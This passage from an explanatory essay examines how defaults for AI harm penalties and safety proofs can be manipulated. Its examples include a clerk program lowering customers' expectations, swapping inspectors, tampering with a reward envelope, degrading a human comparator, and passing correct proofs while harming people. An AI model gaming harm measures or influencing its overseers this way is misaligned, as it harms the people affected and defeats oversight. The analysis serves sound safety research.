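But circumstances also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose a resident falls ill, and the best care the home can provide would leave her at 0.6. With a default of 1, the simplified penalty would penalize the home by 0.4 every quarter even if its care was perfect. The full formula from Beckers and colleagues avoids this by using the best alternative, 0.6, when it is lower than the default. But if the home then sells its physiotherapy equipment and can only keep her at 0.4, the formula counts leaving her at 0.4 as harmless. The sale may also go unpenalized, as Alice's empty wallet did, if the home had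 already decided not to use the equipment.

A fixed default also cannot rise as standards improve. If a hospital measured harm against the survival rates of 1930, it could withhold antibiotics from its patients and, by that measure, not harm most of them.

### Leaving the agent's influence out of the calculation

Instead of freezing the default, designers can let it change but ignore the agent's effect on it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are one example, and customers' expectations seem to be another.

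The designer chooses a default action, ā, and works out what the delicate part would have been like if the agent had taken it. The agent then scores every other action as if the delicate part had turned out that way. Applied to the harm penalty, an action a scores

U(a) − λ × max(0, d(ā) − U(a))

where d(ā) is the default utility that would have resulted from ā. In the numerical example, d(ā) stays at 0.8 whatever the agent does. Giving up 0.05 of U to lower people's expectations now scores 0.45 − 0.35λ, which is worse than 0.5 − 0.3λ at every λ.

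Someone still has to choose a default action, because this method uses one to calculate the default utility. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a policy that the designers trust, such as, perhaps, a well-run competitor's policy in the golf shop example. If nobody can simulate such a policy, they suggest assuming a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or assuming it stays at its present value if it changes little.

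In an example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can take the long path for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent that scores its actions as if the person would stay on the path takes the long path.

If the person is already in the river, however, the agent takes the short path, even if it accidentally pushed them in a moment earlier. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this behavior, because the agent adapts to its current situation. It is less desirable for a harm penalty. Each new calculation starts from the present state, so a program that had accidentally lowered its customers' expectations would go on to use the lower default.

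Such accidents may be common. In a second experiment, a simulated recommender was rewarded for clicks, and users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Treating their preferences as delicate made them change less, with little loss of accuracy. But they still drifted, and did so somewhat even when articles were shown at random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not chosen to change it are unlikely to damage it. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable. People's expectations of privacy were fairly stable in the surveys around *Riley*, but a customer who waits a month for his golf clubs learns to expect a long wait, whatever caused the delay.

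Experiments alone also cannot reveal these effects over more than one time step. Designers need a simulator or additional assumptions about the causal model.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) moves the point of comparison further back, to before the agent was switched on. In its example, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that reward itself. But if it must instead maximise the reward people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For the golf shop, the default would be what customers would expect if the clerk had never worked there. This excludes her earlier influence as well as her next action, but the estimate becomes less reliable the longer she stays.

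An actual comparison could replace some of the guesswork. Stuart_Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, suggests making the outcome depend on a random event that the AI cannot influence, such as a recorded result that nobody has revealed yet. A chain of 100 golf shops could draw lots, run its new ordering program in 99 of them, and take the default from the remaining shop. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano objects to using extremely unlikely events, because the agent's behaviour then depends on what people would do in a bizarre situation. For instance, if a button that works 99.9999% of the time failed, people would probably panic and turn off the machine. The chain avoids this problem because one shop actually runs without the program. But that shop's customers will hear about waits at the other 99, so the program can still affect what they expect.

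### Unriggable and uninfluenceable defaults

Armstrong and colleagues also state two conditions for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. A harm-averse agent that learns its default is such an agent, because the default is part of the objective it maximises.

- A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is always the same whatever policy it follows.
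- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward function, or its probabilities, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and the sum runs over every possible environment μ. The history changes how likely each environment seems, but the link from environment to reward function, P(R | μ), does not depend on what the agent does.

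The paper's example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Success as a banker is easier and brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals their opinion, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing the parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds of each answer are the same whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence it, since the choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents disagree.

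Unriggability is a weaker condition than uninfluenceability, and it leaves a serious gap for a harm penalty because an agent can still lower the expected harm without making anyone better off. Suppose a delivery program's customers have a well-being of 0.4 on busy days and 0.8 on quiet days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A strict inspector uses a default of 0.8 and a lenient one uses 0.4. The strict inspector is assigned to busy days and the lenient one to quiet days, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The program can swap these assignments before it knows what kind of day is coming. Each inspector still sets the default half of the time, so the process is unriggable and the average default is still 0.6. But the expected harm falls to zero, because the lower default now applies on busy days, when customers' well-being is also lower.

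Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if we allow enough possible environments. The two processes have the same optimal behaviour, so the program would still make the swap and the problem with the roster remains. Even when the agent cannot influence the default, someone still has to check that the facts it depends on make a sensible standard.

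Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, the child still asks her and ends up with 9 points as a banker, even though the visit wastes a point under either career's reward function. In a small grid world where both parents would have said "doctor", an agent learned not to ask them. It gave both careers equal weight until it asked, so it went straight for the money, expecting to score 4.9, but scored −0.1 by the correct standard. A second agent, whose standard was what the mother would have said if asked, collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9. A harm-averse program could similarly avoid checking what the shop had promised its customers.

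Either condition requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process which humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The consumer body would have to decide beforehand what evidence should lead to a higher standard, rather than simply raising the standard when it learned something new, and it would have to make sure the clerk had no control over that evidence.

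### Judging the whole policy

An agent that leaves the cash at home and then decides not to tip escapes judgement if each decision is evaluated separately, but not if both are evaluated as one policy. An evaluator can do the latter by comparing everything the agent does with a default policy that starts at the same moment. Richens and colleagues allow a default policy in their definition, and Everitt and colleagues note that the single decision in their diagrams can represent the choice of a whole policy.

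If the decision is the whole policy, the agent cannot make its alternative worse. Emptying the till, swearing an oath and taking over the pump are all parts of that decision, so they don't affect the outcome of the default policy. Under the default policy, the till is full, nobody swears an oath and the old pump keeps running by itself.

Judging whole policies does not stop an agent from lowering people's expectations. If the default is the level of well-being that people have come to expect, a policy of gradual cuts will lower that default over time. The default needs to be a policy, or a level that the agent cannot change.

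An evaluator also has to decide how to add up harm over time. Suppose a shop's program wrongly takes $100 from Bob on Monday and pays him $100 on Friday. If the evaluator looks only at Bob's final balance, the program did him no harm, even if he missed his rent on Wednesday. If the evaluator adds up Bob's losses day by day, the missing $100 counts as a loss on each day from Monday to Thursday. But daily counting also gives a program an incentive to refund a fine it properly collected, which is the offsetting problem.

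Harm is also harder to detect when a large organisation splits a decision between programs. Suppose one program decides how much cash Alice carries and another decides whether she tips. The cash program leaves her money at home, and the tipping program would have refused to tip anyway. Changing only one program's whole policy would still leave the waiter with nothing, so neither policy counts as harming him. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out that formal work on incentives has mostly covered one agent making one decision, and proposes extending it to several agents. Until such methods exist, a regulator could treat all of one company's programs as a single agent, though this would not help if two companies ran them.

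### What the agent owes

If the default is based on what the agent owes, the agent can't change it by changing expectations when the obligation comes from a payment, a contract or a professional duty. This default also works better than the other repairs when someone restarts the comparison. Bob's claim to his golf clubs dates from the day he paid, so a new clerk or a new version of the program still has to honor it.

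But the agent may be able to change what is owed. If the shop owes delivery "within the period stated in our terms", the clerk can rewrite the terms for future customers. She can also ask Bob to sign a waiver in return for a small discount. People often agree to such changes willingly, and a rule that ignored every change would prevent those bargains. But if the rule accepted every signature, an agent would have a reason to collect signatures from people who did not read what they signed. Someone therefore has to judge whether the consent was genuine, and the agent may influence that judgment too.

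The duty also needs to cover preparation. If Alice owes the waiter only a tip out of whatever she is carrying, she can avoid tipping by leaving her cash at home. That no longer works if she owes a reasonable tip and has to bring the means to pay it. Contract terms and professional rules often include such duties, but designers would have to write them into the default.

### Taking the largest harm

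An evaluator who cannot settle on a default could calculate the harm under every possible default and use the largest figure. This rule is cautious, and lowering one default does not help the agent as long as another gives a higher figure.

If the possible defaults include every action open to the agent, the golf clubs problem returns: giving Bob the clubs counts as harming him if Alice could have added a car. An agent could also reduce the largest harm by removing the option that produced it. For example, if Alice sold her car, giving Bob the clubs would no longer count as harming him.

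A short list of reasonable defaults works better. Suppose the consumer body judges the clerk by three defaults: her shop's normal service (worth 0.8 to a customer), the contract (0.75), and the normal service in the whole trade (0.7). Customers currently have 0.5, so the largest harm is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. As before, the clerk can give up 0.05 of her customers' well-being to lower her own shop's norm to 0.45. The largest harm is then measured against the contract, and it is still 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3. Since the harm is unchanged, she loses 0.05 overall, whatever the value of λ.

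Under the same list, Alice would be free to keep her golf clubs, because no custom or contract requires her to give them away. But someone has to draw up the list. Each addition makes the agent more cautious and may hide real differences in harm, as happened with the two treatments. The clerk could also defeat the list if she controlled everything on it, as a company might if it ran most of the trade and wrote the contracts.

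### Comparing with a human in charge

Marklund and colleagues report another baseline, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021. At each step, the agent can act or delegate to a human, and the baseline is the performance of an agent that always delegates. Kosoy calls the underlying idea the Hippocratic principle.

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains how delegation works in an earlier paper by Kosoy. The human and the AI have the same possible actions, as if they took turns at one keyboard. The paper assumes that the human avoids irreversible mistakes and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI watches the human, takes only actions that it is fairly confident the human could take in that situation, and delegates to the human less as it learns.

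For some tasks, this baseline makes more sense than inaction. When a self-driving car reaches a red light, doing nothing means driving on, but a competent driver who took the wheel would stop. The method is harder to apply when the human cannot take over the agent's actions, as with a robot whose arm moves in ways a human arm cannot.

This default has a weakness, because the agent may be able to influence the human. Suppose a claims clerk would have paid every valid refund in full, giving each customer a utility of 1. A program takes over and pays half, which gives each customer 0.6, while the clerk watches. After two years she thinks half is normal and would pay that herself. The half refunds cause no harm compared with what would happen if the program delegated to her today, but each causes a harm of 0.4 compared with what would have happened if it had delegated to her from the first day.

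The program may not need to change the clerk's standards. It could let her forget how to process claims, give her misleading summaries, or delegate only when a case has already gone wrong. For example, a car that offers the driver the wheel only when it is already skidding towards a wall will compare well with the driver. Each of these tactics also undermines the assumption that the human is competent when in control.

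Starting the comparison on the agent's first day removes most of this influence, because an agent that always delegated would not have trained the clerk to accept half refunds. But the evaluator must then estimate how the clerk would have behaved if she had not spent two years watching the program. Records of her decisions before the program arrived would help, as would the decisions of colleagues in an office that never used it.

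Marklund and colleagues' own baseline, in which nobody deploys the agent, avoids the difficulty. Its value is an average over everything the designer is unsure about before deployment, so the agent cannot change it later. But such an average cannot show whether the agent harmed Bob.

### The repairs compared

The table shows how fully each repair closes the four routes. "Closed" means the agent gains nothing by using the route, although the agent may still shift the default by accident.

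| Repair | Lowering expectations | Removing options | Exploiting the starting moment | Worsening its own alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default utility fixed in advance | Closed: the figure does not follow expectations | Open: the harm still falls with the best alternative | Partly closed: someone may record a new figure after the agent has acted | Closed: the agent's plans do not affect the figure |
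| Default calculated without the agent's influence | Closed: the agent's effect on expectations does not count | Partly closed: only if the calculation also restores lost options | Partly closed: only if it goes back to before the agent's first act | Closed: designers choose the comparison without using the agent's record |
| Unriggable default | Partly closed: the average cannot fall, but the agent may choose when a low default applies | Open: the condition covers the default, not the alternatives | Open: the agent may have acted before the learning began | Partly closed: it rules out lowering the average by behaving badly in a trial |
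| Uninfluenceable default | Closed: the agent can only discover the default | Open: the condition covers the default, not the alternatives | Open: the relevant facts may include the agent's earlier acts | Closed: the agent's later conduct cannot change the default |
| Whole policy compared with a default policy | Closed: expectations play no part, unless the evaluator uses a default utility instead | Closed: the default policy keeps the options | Partly closed: a new version of the agent may get a new start | Closed: the default policy contains no oath or hired accomplice |
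| What the agent owes | Partly closed: contracts do not follow expectations, but customs do | Partly closed: only if the agent also has to keep the means to pay | Closed for existing debts: they survive a restart | Closed: a debt does not depend on what the agent would otherwise do |
| Largest harm over a short list of defaults | Partly closed: the agent has to lower every high default on the list | Open: losing an option can reduce the harm under all of them | Partly closed: only if the list includes an early start | Closed if at least one demanding default ignores the agent's plans |
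| Always delegating to a human, from the current step | Open: the human's standards can fall too | Open: the human inherits whatever options remain | Open: the agent chooses when to hand over | Partly closed: the agent's own plans drop out, but it can make the human perform worse |
| Always delegating to a human, from the first day | Closed: the human never gets used to the agent's conduct | Closed: the human starts with all the options | Partly closed: a new version of the agent may get a new first day | Closed: the agent's later conduct cannot affect the imagined human |

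## What a proof that a system does no harm covers

An engineer who has chosen a default may want a proof that the agent never causes more than a certain amount of harm, as well as a penalty in the agent's objective. Such a proof starts from a model of the agent's surroundings and shows that the harm relative to the default stays within a limit in every course of events the model allows.

What this guarantees to the people affected depends on how the proof treats the default. Let ω be a course of events, h the harm, d the default and ε the limit. The proof can take three forms:

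- *Fixed default*: h(ω, d₀) ≤ ε for every ω, where d₀ is a constant that someone chose beforehand.
- *Set of defaults*: h(ω, d) ≤ ε for every ω and for every d in a stated set.
- *Computed default*: h(ω, d(ω)) ≤ ε for every ω, where the model calculates d(ω) from variables that the agent can affect.

### Correct proofs that miss a loss

The agent could either leave a person with a utility of 0.5 and a default utility of 0.8, or lower both to 0.45. An engineer who checked these two policies would find the following harms.

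| Policy | Fixed default of 0.8 | Every default from 0.7 to 0.8 | Computed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves expectations alone | 0.30 | At most 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lowers expectations | 0.35 | At most 0.35 | 0 |

If the limit is 0.1, neither policy passes with a fixed default or a set of defaults. With a computed default, the policy that is worse for the person passes and the better one fails, even though the proof is correct. This can happen even if no agent tries to manipulate anything. A developer who generates thousands of policies and keeps those that pass will tend to keep policies that lower the default.

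A set of default utilities adds little to a single fixed one. Harm never falls as the default utility rises, so only the highest value in the set matters. A set of default actions can be much harder to satisfy. In the example of the two treatments, each treatment has an expected harm of 0.16 when the other is the default, and giving no treatment does worse. If the set contains all three options and the limit on expected harm is 0.1, no option meets the limit.

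The other manipulations can also occur when the proof is correct. Every statement in the middle column of the table below is true in the earlier example it comes from.

| Example | What a proof could establish | What happens to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Care home | Harm relative to the previous quarter never exceeds 0.05 | Her well-being falls from 1 to 0 in twenty small steps |
| Tip | Neither leaving the cash at home nor deciding not to tip causes harm | The waiter loses $20 |
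| Pump | Compared with stopping now, the agent never causes harm | The person stays at 0.4 instead of 1 |
| Refunds | Compared with the program's record, no half refund causes harm | Customers get nothing during the trial and half afterwards |

The default utility in the waiter example was constant, so the example shows that even a proof with a fixed default can fail to cover a loss if the agent can influence the alternatives.

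### A harm constraint for vehicles

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) build a limit on harm into reinforcement learning for vehicles. A common training method penalises an agent for breaking a safety rule and raises the penalty until the agent complies. But if some vehicles start too close to a wall to avoid hitting it, the violations never stop, and the penalty grows until it disrupts learning. Vaskov and colleagues therefore penalise only violations that the agent causes or makes worse.

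They adapt the definition of Richens and colleagues. At each state the vehicle reaches, let W be its worst future violation and W̄ the worst violation if a default policy had taken over at that state. Later violations count for less. The harm is

H = E[max{0, W − max(0, W̄)}]

where the default policy meets the same random events as the vehicle did, or similar ones. Training aims to reduce the largest harm in each run to zero. The default policy brakes as hard as possible. A small rover also steers towards the middle of its corridor, while a truck with a trailer keeps its wheels at their current angle.

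Vaskov and colleagues prefer a default policy to a default utility because a reasonable default utility would have to change with what the vehicle could still achieve from its present speed and position. Working that out requires an analysis of the vehicle's possible states, actions and movements, whereas with a default policy they can simulate what braking would have done. They compare only one learned policy with one default, and say that settings with several agents or policies may need elements of Beckers and colleagues' definition.

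They link harm to *viability theory*, which studies whether a system can stay within given limits. The *viability kernel* is the set of starting states from which some choice of actions avoids every violation. The default policy has its own, usually smaller, kernel of states from which braking would be safe. W̄ is never positive inside the default policy's kernel, so zero harm there means no violation. Outside it, zero harm means only that the vehicle does no worse than the default.

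In simulation, the rover drove around a U-shaped track with uncertain friction, and the truck parked trailers whose exact dimensions it could not observe. Vaskov and colleagues tested ten training methods from 20,000 random starts. The "safe" columns below give the share of starts inside the default's kernel from which the vehicle avoided a violation.

| What training limited | Rover: safe | Rover: caused harm | Truck: safe | Truck: caused harm |
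|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation over all starts, relative to the default's | 96% | 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Average violation from each state, relative to the default's | 97% | 5% | 92% | 14% |
| Amount of harm | 96% | 5% | 94% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

Limiting the probability of harm worked best for the rover, and limiting the amount worked best for the truck. Vaskov and colleagues explain that once a collision is unavoidable, the truck can avoid causing harm only by braking exactly as hard as the default, which a learned policy with some randomness rarely does. Simulating the default added 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the truck's. Harm did not reach zero in either task, so these results show that the constraint helps, not that it guarantees no harm.

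The default depends on states the agent has produced. The comparison starts from wherever the vehicle is, and the truck's default keeps the wheel angle that the learned policy chose. Suppose a truck accelerates towards a wall until it is too late to brake. From then on, the default of braking would also end in a crash, so a crash that is no worse causes no harm relative to that default.

The formula still counts this truck's crash as harm, because it also makes the comparison from every earlier state. Before the truck accelerated, braking would have prevented the crash, and W includes the crash because it covers the truck's whole future. If training achieved zero harm, the comparison from the first state would rule out this trick by itself. But no comparison goes back further than the first state, so if a new run starts with the truck already too close to the wall, the earlier acceleration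 no longer counts. Li and colleagues' bound on the harm rate is weaker in this respect, because it applies to each treatment decision separately.

### World model, specification and verifier

Vaskov and colleagues check their constraint by running simulations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want high-assurance guarantees for AI systems in general, including much more capable ones. Their framework divides the work among three components:

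- The *world model* describes what may follow from each action in each state. Where designers are unsure of the probabilities, it gives a set of possible distributions.
- The *safety specification* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. This could be the probability that the policy harms someone.
- The *verifier* calculates or bounds that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

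Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is difficult to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can often find a *proxy*, something easier to measure that normally goes along with harm, but the proxy may stop being a reliable measure of harm once a capable system optimises for it.

An appendix offers a simplified version of Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm as "an appealing starting point". Halpern is an author of both papers. The default is the "expected or 'normal' utility in the given scenario" and comes "as part of the model". This wording allows a fixed default or one that the model computes from what people currently experience. A world model learned from data might well learn a lower "normal" after the system had treated people badly for a year.

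The framework could prevent this, because a specification can include counterfactual questions and *hyperproperties*, which concern several possible runs of a system taken together. An engineer could therefore require that the computed default never fall below its value under a trusted policy. In the numerical example, the policy that lowers the default from 0.8 to 0.45 would fail this condition. She could use the graphical test from Everitt and colleagues to find where she needs such a condition.

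A model can also be deliberately vague. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, explains in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, it can state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If a model similarly allowed the default to be anything from 0.45 to 0.8 whatever the agent did, the proof would have to hold for 0.8 as well, so the agent would gain nothing by lowering people's expectations.

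Both tools depend on the world model. If the model omits the effect of a shop's conduct on its customers' expectations, the engineer's extra condition holds in the model but not in the shop. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the more general point that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic when the agent's whole class of world models is wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area and notes that they remain hard to build. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

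Small errors also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven policy meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. They suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then checking it again. But if the engineer also recalculates the default at every check, the care home could pass every one.

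### Whether the proof only moves the question

One objection to these proofs is that they assume much of the answer to the question people care about. Whether a hospital harms a patient by relying on software depends largely on what care he could expect. Someone has to decide that before the verifier starts, and the verifier then uses the decision as a premise. A "no harm" certificate may therefore make a disputed value judgement look mathematically proven.

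Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people have to make this judgement. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system includes a specification that expresses society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They favour writing it down because regulators and the public can then challenge it, as they can challenge the assumptions behind safety assessments in other industries. Ammann compares this approach with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles that anyone can read, although it is not entirely clear how they affect the model's behaviour.

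This defence is strongest for a fixed default. The patient's family can see that the hospital used 0.5 and argue for 0.8. With a computed default, they would have to examine a formula and the model that supplies its inputs, and find out whether the hospital can influence them. The default may also be lower next year without anyone deciding to lower it.

A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. Ammann thinks the framework suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as managing electrical grids, better than problems that depend on individual people's actions. A default based on expectations seems to belong to the second group.

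Defenders can also avoid the default by proving something simpler. In a comment on the post, Steve Omohundro, another author of the framework, gives the example of a DNA synthesis machine. A biosafety board lists the sequences that are safe to make, and the proof shows that the machine will make nothing else. The board still makes the difficult judgement about which sequences are safe, but the proof requires no comparison with an imagined world.

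*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Moon and Varshney verify the software that carries out an agent's actions and assume nothing about the agent, so their proof has to hold for every action the agent could request. The rules can refer to the requested action, its external effect, and the state of the system before and after. They have proved such rules for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified software, and it does not cover whether what the agent says is true.

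A rule of this kind could stop the golf shop clerk from deleting Bob's order. For example, "Never remove a paid order before delivery" would forbid the deletion. "Hand over the clubs for every paid order on the computer" would not be enough, because she could delete the order first and still comply. Someone still has to decide that paid orders should be protected, but the clerk cannot weaken the rule by making customers wait.

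Funders are also moving towards applications where such rules are common. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying six teams through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme to study how specifications and verification can reflect society's values. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would broaden the programme's mathematical toolkit instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use it, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). It now expects to start with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where a typical requirement might be that nobody can log in without the right credentials.

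Simple rules work less well when every option leaves someone worse off. A rule against giving any drug that might kill the patient would forbid treatment 2, even if it were the only treatment available and saved four patients for each one it harmed. A rule that allowed the drug when it did more good than harm would again need a default action.
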